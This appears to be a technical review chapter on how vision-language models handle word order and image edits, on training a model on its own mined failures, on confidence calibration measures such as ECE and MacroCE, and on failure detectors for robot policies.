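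### Why CLIP can ignore word order

CLIP turns images into vectors with one network and captions into vectors with another, and neither network receives the other's input. This makes search fast, because a search engine can compute the vectors for a million photographs once and compare every new query with them. But everything in a caption, including who is doing what to whom, has to fit into one vector, and CLIP's contrastive loss seldom requires the vector to capture that much detail.

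Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how well CLIP matches captions to photographs when the word order or image layout is scrambled. With both intact, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of 5,000 COCO photographs. It still did so for 34% when they shuffled the words of every caption, and for 28% when they left the captions alone but cut each photograph into nine pieces and rearranged them.

In NegCLIP's detailed results, CLIP scored 59% on pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" before any further training. Ordinary training on captions raised accuracy to 63%, and training on the same captions with word-swapped versions and similar images added raised it to 81%. The swapped captions and similar images therefore account for 18 of the 22 points gained.

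The gain varies greatly by relation, as these accuracies in percent show.

| Relation | CLIP | Ordinary further training | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| on | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| to the left of | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| behind | 56 | 34 | 29 |

A model can choose "the man is wearing the shirt" over "the shirt is wearing the man" without looking at the picture, because only the first makes sense. With "to the left of", either order of the objects makes sense, and NegCLIP did no better than guessing on 7,741 test cases. It did much worse than guessing on "behind", as if it had learned to prefer one order regardless of the picture. Ordinary training also produced most of that drop.

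### Finding the wrong caption without the image

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that most tests of this kind have this weakness. They had two text-only models, one that rates a statement's plausibility and one that rates its grammar, choose between the captions without the image. On nine of ten existing tests, at least one of the two beat all 17 versions of CLIP. On the test of attaching attributes to the right objects, the plausibility model scored 82.6% and the best CLIP 63.4%. NegCLIP scored 71% on that test, which is better than CLIP but worse than the text-only plausibility model.

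To remove these clues, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions, and checked by hand that each was wrong for its photograph. They then computed how much higher or lower each text-only model scored the correct caption than the wrong one. For each size of gap, they kept equal numbers of pairs in which the correct caption scored higher and lower, and discarded the rest. The text-only models score about 50% on the 7,512 pairs that remain.

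They then trained CLIP on COCO captions with different kinds of wrong captions. The table gives the accuracy in percent on wrong captions produced by simple rules and on the new wrong captions.

| Wrong captions in training | Rules, word replaced | Rules, words swapped | SugarCrepe, word replaced | SugarCrepe, words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Word replaced | 94.5 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
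| Words swapped | 82.9 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| (People) | 95.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.5 |

Training on swapped words raised accuracy by almost 26 points on swaps made by rules, but by only about five points on SugarCrepe's swaps, even though there was plenty of room to improve. The gap was largest for negation. Training on captions with an added "no" or "not" raised accuracy on such captions from 61.2% to 99.5%, but the model only had to learn that captions containing these words are wrong. The same training changed no SugarCrepe score by more than 0.6 points.

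### Rejecting harmless changes

A model can also learn to reject any caption that looks altered, including correct ones. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by giving each image three captions: the original, a rewording that is still correct, and a wrong one. For "cutting board next to pan", the rewording replaces "next to" with "near", and the wrong caption replaces it with "far from". In another set, the rewording swaps two phrases, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". A model passes only if it scores both correct captions higher than the wrong one.

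The table compares this test with the usual one, which leaves out the rewording. DAC-LLM is an earlier model trained on hard negatives and on several new captions for each image. Kamath and colleagues trained the two models listed below it.

| Model | Replaced word, usual test | Replaced word, with rewording | Swap, usual test | Swap, with rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
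| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| Hard negatives and rewordings | 69.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.1 |

Any model will tend to score lower on the stricter test, because it has two conditions and guessing succeeds one time in three instead of one in two. But DAC-LLM's score fell by 38.7 points on replaced words, far more than CLIP's 14.9. DAC-LLM ranked one correct caption above the wrong one and the other below it for 40% of the images, compared with 23% for CLIP. NegCLIP did this slightly less often than CLIP on replaced words (21.5%), but more often on swaps (26.4% against 21.7%), the kind of change it had trained on.

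Most of the models trained on hard negatives still beat CLIP on the stricter test, so the training helped, but much less than the usual test suggests.

Kamath and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, in which every altered caption is wrong. A model can therefore succeed by detecting the alteration, without working out what it means. DAC-LLM's average scores fit this explanation, because it scored rewordings that kept the meaning (0.131) slightly lower than wrong captions (0.134), and both lower than the originals (0.160).

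Their remedy was to add a harmless rewording, written by the language model Llama 2, for each of 591,753 training captions. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised accuracy on the stricter test by 2.3 points for replaced words and 0.6 for swaps, but lowered accuracy on the usual test. A model trained on rewordings without hard negatives scored only 49.8% on replaced words, presumably because it could learn that alterations never matter. The benefit was also narrow, since a model trained on both harmless and harmful swaps scored 51.6% on replaced words. The training data must therefore include harmless examples of every kind of change.

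### Changing the image as well as the caption

These tests change only the caption. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) also edits the picture. It contains 80 generated scenes, each with many objects, and 1,776 edited versions of them. In one edit, a red metal tin on a garden cart becomes blue, and "red" changes to "blue" in the caption. An edit alters 8% of the pixels on average. In older tests that use two separate pictures, about 97% of the pixels differ, so a model may be able to match captions to pictures using the background.

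A model scores both captions against both pictures and passes if both correct matches score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time, because four of the 24 possible orderings put the correct matches on top. Delisle and Perona tested 22 models that, like CLIP, encode images and text separately, and all of them did worse than that. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, passed 13.9% of the time. It scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an older test in which the two pictures differ in many ways.

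A model that scores below 16.7% may still be picking up some of the edits. A model would always fail if it rated the caption and the picture separately and added the two numbers, ignoring how well they fit together. The two correct matches would then have the same total as the two wrong ones, so they could never both be higher. CLIP's 4.4% is therefore a sign of slight sensitivity to the edits.

NegCLIP passed 7.0% of the time. Delisle and Perona compare this with 7.8% for another version of CLIP, and conclude that training on wrong captions does not carry over to edited images. But NegCLIP started from the kind of CLIP that scored 4.4%, so the training seems to have helped a little.

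The type of edit affected the pass rate more than the choice of model did. When one object changed color, the models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the time. When two objects exchanged colors, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8% of the time. They can often detect that something is blue but can rarely identify which object is blue. The exception, DreamLIP, was trained on detailed captions and passed 18.6% of the color exchanges.

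Chatbots that accept images can compare a picture and a caption directly, without first reducing each to one vector. Delisle and Perona tested such chatbots on a sample of 200 edits, asking them to choose between two captions or two pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of the edits, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0%. Delisle and Perona did not include stronger models that already existed when the test appeared in October 2026.

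### Training a model on its own mistakes

*VisMin* (2024) trains models on single edits of this kind. Each example pairs two images that differ in one object, attribute, count or spatial relation, and each image has its own caption. COCO-Counterfactuals and RePair supply similar pairs. VisMin uses the same 64,392 training edits for every model, regardless of which mistakes that model makes.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, instead looked for the mistakes of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and trained it on them. The model takes images and text and answers in words. They left the photographs unedited and used a program to generate pairs of yes-or-no questions about them from existing COCO and GQA annotations. The two questions in a pair differ in one detail and have opposite answers. The table shows the five types of pair and how often the model got at least one of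 the two answers wrong, in a search of 500,000 pairs per type.

| Type | Example | Pairs failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Is there a lamp? / Is there a picture? | 14.2 |
| Attribute | Is there a white drape? / a purple drape? | 25.9 |
| Spatial relation | Is there a car above a skateboard? / below a skateboard? | 53.7 |
| Counting | Is there exactly one toilet? / Are there exactly six toilets? | 6.7 |
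| Negation | Is there a toaster to the left of a knife? / no toaster? | 10.7 |

When one of the researchers checked 100 of these failures against the photographs, only 45 were clear errors by the model. Another 37 had a wrong label, and 18 were ambiguous.

A search for a model's failures tends to collect wrong labels, as does SDRO's search for the edits with the highest loss. Suppose 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, and the model answers 90% of questions correctly whether or not their labels are right. It will make 90 real mistakes on the 900 questions with correct labels. It will also be marked wrong on 90 of the 100 mislabeled questions because it answered them correctly, so half of the 180 apparent failures will have wrong labels.

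Qi and Wang filtered the failures with three other models: Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model received the photograph and one question at a time, without the stored answer, and replied yes, no or uncertain. They kept a pair only if at least two of the three models agreed with the stored answer to each question. The filter kept 33.1% of 45,430 failures. Of the 100 that the researcher had checked, it removed 36 of the 37 with wrong labels but also 15 of the 45 real errors. Because those 100 were also used to set up the filter, it may do somewhat worse on others. In a check of 200 of the resulting training answers, 10 contained a false statement, which in five cases was a wrong count.

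The filter left 15,000 pairs, of which 12,000 were for training. The model learned to answer first and then state the fact, as in "No, there is one toilet, not six." Half of the training mix was "replay" data, ordinary tasks such as describing a picture or answering a question about a chart. For two thirds of these tasks, the target was the original model's answer, to keep the model from forgetting what it could already do. Without replay data, the model lost 13.8 points on one general benchmark of visual questions.

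### Repairs on held-out failures

Qi and Wang measured the result in five ways. They tested the model on 1,500 held-out failures, with new photographs but the same types of question. They repeated this test with a black image in place of each photograph, to measure how much the model could answer from the question alone. For a third test, they drew 747 pairs from all the generated questions, including those the model had answered correctly. One researcher labeled these pairs without seeing the stored answers. They also used four outside benchmarks, which they chose before testing any trained model on them, and five benchmarks that had guided the development of the method.

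The trained model answered 82.8% of the held-out failures correctly, compared with 10.0% for the original model. The original model got a few right because the instruction before each question was slightly different from the one used in the search. But Qi and Wang trained a simple classifier on the text of the questions, and it got both answers right on 73.2% of the same pairs. The counting questions, for instance, use the singular only for a count of one, and answering yes to every singular question and no to every plural one gets 78.7% of the held-out counting pairs right. With a black image, the trained model still got 47.5% of all the pairs right.

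### What improved and what got worse

The independently labeled pairs are a better test because they include questions the model could already answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs with both answers correct. The two VisMin rows use the same model, replay data and amount of training.

| Training | Object | Attribute | Spatial | Counting | Negation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 88.0 | 66.7 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 87.4 |
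| Replay data only | 95.9 | 88.7 | 60.7 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| VisMin, original format | 95.2 | 88.0 | 68.2 | 98.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| VisMin, as yes-or-no questions | 91.8 | 85.8 | 67.8 | 97.8 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
| Unfiltered failures | 90.0 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 98.7 | 37.8 | 80.8 |
| Filtered failures | 96.6 | 90.3 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 79.7 | 92.4 |

Training on the filtered failures raised overall accuracy by 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 7.5. The whole gain came from spatial relations. On the other four types combined, accuracy fell from about 92.6% to 91.3%.

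The spatial gain is large and does not depend on clues in the wording. On spatial pairs that the question-only classifier got wrong, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 97.5%. Most of the improvement was on "above" and "below", where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 95.6%, since the model was already good at left and right. These figures apply to clear cases, because the researcher looked at 372 spatial pairs and kept only 150 for the test. Most of the rejected pairs had a question with no definite answer or two questions with the same answer.

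The held-out failures were a misleading test of negation. The trained model got 88.9% of them right, but its accuracy on the independently labeled negation pairs fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. Only 146 of the 2,400 negation pairs in training were about something absent from the picture, compared with half of those in the independent test. Accuracy on these test pairs fell from 88.0% to 65.9%, while accuracy on negations about objects in the picture rose from 89.3% to 93.6%. The model got worse at the kind of negation its training data mostly lacked, as Joshi and He found with narrow edits to text.

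Choosing the model's own failures added little on the independent test. Qi and Wang also trained a model on randomly drawn pairs that had passed the same filter, only 22.9% of which were failures. This model got 73.4% of the held-out failures right, more than nine points below the model trained on mined failures, but it scored 92.0% on the independent test, almost the same as the other model. No comparison model was trained on single questions without their opposites, so we don't know how much of the spatial gain depends on the contrast.

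The results for VisMin are similar. Training in VisMin's own format raised accuracy from 74.3% to 92.1% on its spatial test, in which the model chooses which of two pictures fits a caption. It made no clear difference on the independent pairs. Those pairs put VisMin at a disadvantage because they come from the same question generator as Qi and Wang's training data.

### New wording and new photographs

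When Qi and Wang paraphrased the spatial questions in the independent test, the trained model's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.3%. The original model scored 62.0% on the paraphrases, so most of the gain remained.

They also used What'sUp, a set of photographs in which the same two objects appear in different arrangements. One photograph shows a scarf under a table. The original model correctly answered both whether the scarf was under the table and whether it was on the table for 84.5% of such photographs, compared with 26.4% for the trained model. The trained model nearly always said yes to "under", correctly, but also said yes to "on" for 70.3% of them. When it had to choose among four captions instead, it picked the right one every time. Evidently it could still tell the arrangements apart, but the training had made it worse at answering yes-or-no questions about them. None of the 24,000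 training questions contained the word "under".

The outside benchmarks give little further support. On CV-Bench 2D, which tests counting and spatial relations, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, but replay data alone raised it by 1.8. On BLINK, a varied set of visual tasks, accuracy fell by 3.3 points. The other benchmarks showed no clear change.

### What the wrong labels did

Qi and Wang also trained the model in the same way on failures from the same search that the three judges had not filtered. On the held-out failures, this training looked only moderately worse than training on the filtered ones, with 76.0% correct instead of 82.8%. On the independent pairs, it lowered the model's accuracy to 80.8%, and the model got 17.6% of the pairs it had originally got right wrong.

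Training on unfiltered failures hurt performance on negation most. The model correctly answered 88.0% of the negation pairs about absent objects before training and 4.0% after. The question-only classifier scored 6.7% on these pairs. On held-out negation failures, the trained model did slightly better with a black image than with the photograph. It had apparently learned to answer negated questions from their wording alone.

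On four of the development benchmarks, Qi and Wang compare the model trained on filtered failures with the one trained on unfiltered failures. The two scored within 0.7 points of each other on each benchmark, so none of these comparisons revealed the problem. A developer who relied on those benchmarks and on the held-out failures would have concluded that the repair had worked.

### Losing the ability to compare two pictures

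Training also made the model worse at a task that was not in the training data. In VisMin's spatial test, the model receives two pictures and a caption, then the same pictures with the opposite caption. The original model chose the right picture both times in 74.3% of cases. After training on the filtered failures, the score fell to 49.6%, averaged over five runs.

Training on the replay data alone lowered the score to 48.4%, so the question pairs were not needed to cause this drop. The original model usually described both pictures before choosing, in an answer of about 131 tokens (words or parts of words). The trained models usually answered with just "First" or "Second", and about half the time they chose the same picture for both captions. When their choice changed with the caption, it was right 96% to 97% of the time, about as often as before. Scores on BLINK's four two-image tasks fell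 by a similar amount, 10.8 points on average, or 7.3 with replay data alone.

Asking the trained model to describe each picture before choosing recovered 10.7 points on average. Qi and Wang also replaced some of the replay data with 750 pairs of photographs, using answers in which the original model had matched both captions correctly. This recovered 12.4 points on average and barely weakened the other repairs, but the gain ranged from 2.6 to 28.9 points across five runs. In the best run, the model had gone back to describing the pictures before choosing.

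## Does it make a model's confidence more trustworthy?

Most studies of edited training data report only accuracy, so there is little direct evidence about confidence. The best evidence comes from question answering, where training on edited questions made a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It is much less clear whether the model's stated confidence percentages also became more accurate.

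### Two ways to score confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

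$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions. It gives five of them 90% confidence and gets three right, and it gives the other five 60% confidence and gets two right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ in the first bin and $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ in the second. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.25$.

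A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If a model got five of ten predictions right and gave all ten 50% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) gave every answer from a question-answering system the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on held-out questions. ECE fell from 30.4% to 2.0%, lower than with any real calibration method they tested.

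They proposed another measure, macro-averaged calibration error (MacroCE), which treats right and wrong answers separately. If $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidence on each group, then

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - \bar{c}_{\text{right}}) + \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}\bigr]$$

In the example, the averages are 0.78 and 0.72, so MacroCE is 0.47. Giving every answer the same confidence always scores 0.5.

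MacroCE depends only on the difference between the model's average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones, so it measures how well confidence separates the two. It doesn't measure whether answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. If we correct the model's two confidence levels to 60% and 40%, its true accuracy in each bin, ECE falls to zero but MacroCE rises slightly, to 0.48. Si and colleagues accept that some applications need middling confidence, which MacroCE penalizes.

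They also found that separation helps people judge whether the system's answers are correct. Twenty annotators worked in groups that saw different confidence scores. Those shown scores with an ECE of 33.1% and a MacroCE of 31.7% did better than those shown scores with an ECE of 4.7% and a MacroCE of 42.5%.

Confidence can come from the model itself or from a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. A calibrator can be reliable even when the first model is badly overconfident, because it can learn, for example, that the first model is right only about 60% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. A better calibrator therefore doesn't prove that the first model's own confidence has become more accurate.

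### Why good calibration can fail after an edit

Calibration holds only for a particular source of data. Suppose 90% of the film reviews that contain "horror" are negative. A classifier that uses only that word labels each of these reviews negative with 90% confidence. On new reviews from the same source it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. An editor then reverses the opinion in every review but leaves "horror" in place. The classifier still labels each review negative with 90% confidence, but now only 10% of them are negative, so its ECE is 0.8. A threshold set on held-out data, such as the alarm threshold of a robot failure detector, can fail in the same way.

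Training on the originals and the edits together would remove this overconfidence, because "horror" would no longer predict the label. But a classifier that still relied on the word alone would be only 50% confident on ordinary reviews, where "negative" is right 90% of the time. To be confident and correct on all the reviews, a classifier has to learn from the words that express the opinion.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this problem in five language models trained on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among those most strongly tied to its label in the dataset. More than 91% of every model's predictions met this definition on both AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, and a hate speech dataset. Yet ECE was 0.01 on AG News and between 0.36 and 0.48 on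 hate speech. The news shortcuts usually led to the right answer on test data from the same source, so ECE did not reveal them. The same shortcuts could still mislead a model, as when it filed a story about diplomacy with "oil-rich" Venezuela under business instead of world news.

Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this only on some tasks. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, BERT used more shortcuts than DeBERTa (67% of predictions against 54%) and had a lower ECE (0.11 against 0.22). When classifying questions, BERT had both the most shortcuts and by far the highest ECE. Their definition of a shortcut also includes useful clues, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The study shows that a model can have a low ECE on familiar data and still rely heavily on shortcuts, but none of the models was trained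 on edited text.

### Training on edited questions

*CATfOOD* is the most direct test of whether edited training data improves confidence. The researchers started with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a phrase from the passage. They added edited questions written by six language models, trained RoBERTa-base on the combined data, and tested the model on six other question-answering datasets.

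To make an edit, a search model first finds passages related to the original question. T5, a small question-writing model, generates a question for each passage, and the program picks the passage whose question is closest to the original. A larger language model then receives the original passage, question and answer as a worked example, and writes a new question and answer for the chosen passage. Four of the six larger models write both in one step, while the two Flan models write the question first and then answer it.

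Next, Flan-UL2 checks whether the passage contains enough information to answer the question. This check sometimes rejects good questions, so the generating model answers each rejected question three times with different random seeds, and the program keeps the question if at least two answers match the original one. A model that checks its own work may repeat its own mistakes, but when one person checked 50 examples from each of several sources, fewer than 5% of those by LLaMA and Flan-UL2 were faulty, compared with about 20% for the older retrieve-generate-filter method.

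The table shows how many edits each source supplied, how far they were from the original questions, and how many points they added to average accuracy on the six new datasets. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, and it averaged 47.7% with SQuAD alone. A distance of 1 is typical of two unrelated questions.

| Source of edits | Edits added | Distance from original | Accuracy gain |
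|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-generate-filter | 87,000 | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| GPT-JT | 45,000 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA | 47,000 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
| Alpaca | 50,000 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 44,000 | 0.68 | 4.2 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 66,000 | 0.71 | 3.0 |
| Flan-UL2 | 71,000 | 0.71 | 4.1 |

Accuracy on SQuAD itself hardly changed.

### Did the calibrators improve?

The researchers trained calibrators on 500 examples each. The simplest kind received only RoBERTa's own confidence. Another kind also received explanation features, which use a method called SHAP to estimate how much different types of word influenced the answer.

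The next table shows results averaged over the six datasets. Calibrator accuracy is the percentage of answers that the calibrator correctly judged to be right or wrong. AUC is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50.

| Training data | Accuracy, confidence only | AUC, confidence only | MacroCE, confidence only | Accuracy, with explanations | AUC, with explanations |
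|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 64.2 | 69.1 | 0.513 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| Retrieve-generate-filter | 65.9 | 74.1 | 0.509 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| LLaMA | 67.7 | 76.9 | 0.493 | 70.9 | 79.7 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 67.4 | 77.1 | 0.490 | 70.2 | 79.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 0.496 | 71.6 | 80.3 |

*CATfOOD* reports relative gains in calibrator accuracy of about 5% (about 3 points) on average and up to about 11% (about 7 points) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. AUC rose more, by about 8 points, which suggests that RoBERTa's own confidence became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

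A calibrator's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model it judges is right. On TriviaQA, the model trained only on SQuAD got 39.1% of the answers right, so calling every answer wrong would be correct about 61% of the time. Its calibrator did no better, at 60.1%. For the model also trained on LLaMA's edits, calling every answer wrong would be correct about 52% of the time, and the calibrator scored 66.9%, so the improvement is larger than the rise from 60.1% to 66.9% suggests. But on SQuAD-Adversarial, which adds distracting sentences to SQuAD passages, every calibrator that used only confidence did slightly worse than calling every answer right.

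With explanation features, the advantage in accuracy mostly disappears, although AUC is still about 3 points higher. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the calibrator for the model trained only on SQuAD was the most accurate. The researchers also added features that capture the meaning of the most influential words, which raised the best average accuracy to 72.1%. They give no result with these features for the SQuAD-only model, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from the edited data.

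MacroCE improves by only about 0.02 and stays close to 0.5, the value that constant confidence would give. On NewsQA, it is 0.530 with LLaMA's edits, which would mean that wrong answers got more confidence on average than right ones. That is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 75.1% on the same dataset. The two measures may use different scores, such as the calibrator's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right and its certainty about its own verdict.

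### Was it the contrast, the variety or the extra data?

The researchers attribute the gains to the diversity of the edits, meaning how far they are from the original question. The older method might change a question about Portugal's World Heritage Sites to ask about Italy's. LLaMA turned a question about how many aircraft Britain produced in 1940 into one about wartime food production, which is closer to a new question on a related subject than to a minimal edit. Looser edits could help because they change more of the robust features. Joshi and He found that edits changing only a few of those features can do harm.

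The three most useful sources made larger changes than the older method, but distance from the originals explains little of the variation in accuracy gain. Across all seven sources, the two have a correlation of about 0.18. Flan-T5-XXL's edits were as far from the originals as Flan-UL2's, yet they helped no more than the older method's. The better results with LLaMA and Flan-UL2 could also come from their lower share of faulty examples or from the larger models' knowledge. The researchers suggest that GPT-NeoxT did well on biomedical questions because it was trained on medical papers.

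The experiment also had no control model trained on the same number of ordinary questions. The SQuAD-only model had 44,000 to 87,000 fewer training examples than the others, so some of the improvement in accuracy and confidence may come from extra data. The amount of data can't explain the advantage over the older method, because that method supplied the most edits.

### Confidence when the image changes

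Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure calibration after training on edits that change the correct answer. *Macro*, for instance, evaluates its edited training data by accuracy. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) reports recall (the share of cancers found), specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) and AUC for four classifiers trained with edited mammograms. For two of them, recall rose, specificity fell and AUC hardly changed. Those two may mostly have given everyone higher cancer scores, and measuring calibration could help show whether they did.

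Other evidence also suggests that vision-language models are overconfident when an image changes. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added increasing noise to the part of an image that contained the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence stayed almost the same. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 69.0% on 48 original samples to 34.5% on edited versions. Its error rate roughly doubled but its training loss quadrupled, which may mean that it was also more confident in its mistakes.

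Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, tested this with pairs of real medical images that had different correct answers to the same question. For cases where the model was right about the first image and wrong about the second, they measured how often its confidence fell, counting ties as half. Confidence that did not depend on the image would score 50%.

They compared the confidence that models state in words with the output of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Two of the methods for stated confidence, RLCR and *VL-Calibration* (2026), train the model to report its confidence accurately. One of the probes, BICR, comes from *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026). The table shows each method's AUC on ordinary questions and its score on the image swaps, in percent.

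| Source of confidence | Qwen3-VL-2B, ordinary | Qwen3-VL-2B, swap | MedGemma-4B, ordinary | MedGemma-4B, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, trained for correct answers only | 53.5 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Stated, RLCR | 82.2 | 53.3 | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| Stated, *VL-Calibration* | 75.6 | 55.3 | 85.1 | 60.8 |
| Probe, SAPLMA | 94.2 | 71.5 | 94.2 | 81.4 |
| Probe, BICR | 93.4 | 72.3 | 93.0 | 80.1 |
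| Probe, DualRead (their own) | 95.2 | 78.4 | 94.7 | 81.9 |

RLCR has the same weakness as the classifier that relied on "horror". On familiar questions, its confidence was a good indicator of whether the answer was right, but it hardly changed when a new image made the answer wrong. The probes did much better, although DualRead's swap score fell to about 63% for both models on questions from other medical datasets.

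BICR is the only one of these methods that trains on altered images. For each question, the probe receives the model's activations with the real image and with a black one. If the model answered correctly with the real image, a loss term penalizes the probe unless its confidence is higher with that image by at least a set margin. Across five vision-language models, BICR had an average ECE of 7.1%, the lowest of the methods Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared. But on the medical image swaps it did about as well as SAPLMA, which trains without altered images. The two probes use different activations, so the comparison is not exact, but training with black images may not help much when the replacement is another real image.

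In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the vision-language model itself. They added noise to the object a question was about, and taught the model to state lower confidence when there was more noise. The table shows ECE on two parts of POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture. The adversarial part asks about absent objects that would be plausible in the scene.

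| Model | Random, before | Random, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.570 | 0.423 | 0.548 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.412 | 0.405 | 0.477 | 0.395 |
| InternVL2 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.180 | 0.095 | 0.379 | 0.240 |

ECE fell in every case, but sometimes only slightly, and both Qwen models were still badly calibrated after training. Calibration did not improve when Zhao and colleagues spread the noise over the whole image, so the gain seems to depend on altering the relevant object. But the noise only hides the evidence and doesn't make a different answer correct. Training on these images can lower a model's confidence when an object is obscured, but it includes no clear images that contradict the expected answer.

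## Can perturbed robot trials improve a detector of robot failures?

A robot failure detector monitors a robot's attempt at a task and raises an alarm when the attempt seems likely to fail. Its developers set the alarm threshold using familiar attempts, so the alarm, like a classifier's confidence, can become unreliable when the scene or instruction changes. Adding slightly altered attempts to the detector's data has helped in simulation and on a real robot arm. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the alterations and how much from having more failures to learn from.

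### Small changes to a robot's task

These detectors monitor vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are programs that control robots. At each step, a VLA policy receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next few movements. It usually starts as a vision-language model, which developers train further on recorded demonstrations. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. VLA policies can attempt tasks that were not in their training data, but *SAFE* (2025) puts their success rate at 30–60% on such tasks, compared with 80–90% on familiar ones.

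*Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2024) adapts contrast sets to test robot policies. Each change is to either the instruction or the scene, and it either preserves or alters the robot's correct behavior. The table gives examples of these four kinds of change from the paper's test of a wheeled robot in a mock studio apartment.

| What changes | Same behavior expected | Different behavior expected |
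|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Reword the route | Name a different final destination |
| Scene | Move an object that doesn't affect the route | Move the destination, or block the robot's path |

The researchers told the robot to pass a lamp and some plants and stop at a bookshelf. It completed the route in all three runs, but when they reworded the instruction, its average progress fell to 33%. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push a block to the right. When the researchers changed "right" to "left" in the instruction, the arm still pushed the block to the right. Label-preserving and label-changing edits of text, respectively, expose the same two opposite faults.

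Altering an existing test also takes less work than setting up a new one. In the apartment, a new test required moving furniture 8.8 meters on average, while four altered versions of an existing test required moving it about one meter in total.

### How the alarm gets its threshold

SAFE adds a probe to a VLA policy. The policy stays fixed, and the probe reads the activations of its last layer at every step. In one version, the risk score is a running total:

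$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $e_\tau$ is the vector of activations at step $\tau$, $g$ is a small neural network, and $\sigma$ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the total in failed rollouts and lowers it in successful ones. It needs only one label per rollout, so nobody has to mark when a rollout went wrong.

In simulation, a successful rollout ends early and a failed one runs until the time limit, so a detector that keeps a running total could separate them perfectly by counting steps. *SAFE* therefore compares all rollouts of a simulated task at the same length. On simulated tasks that were new to the probe, the best version had an average AUC of 78%, compared with 74% for the best older method. On a real robot, no method exceeded 64% on new tasks.

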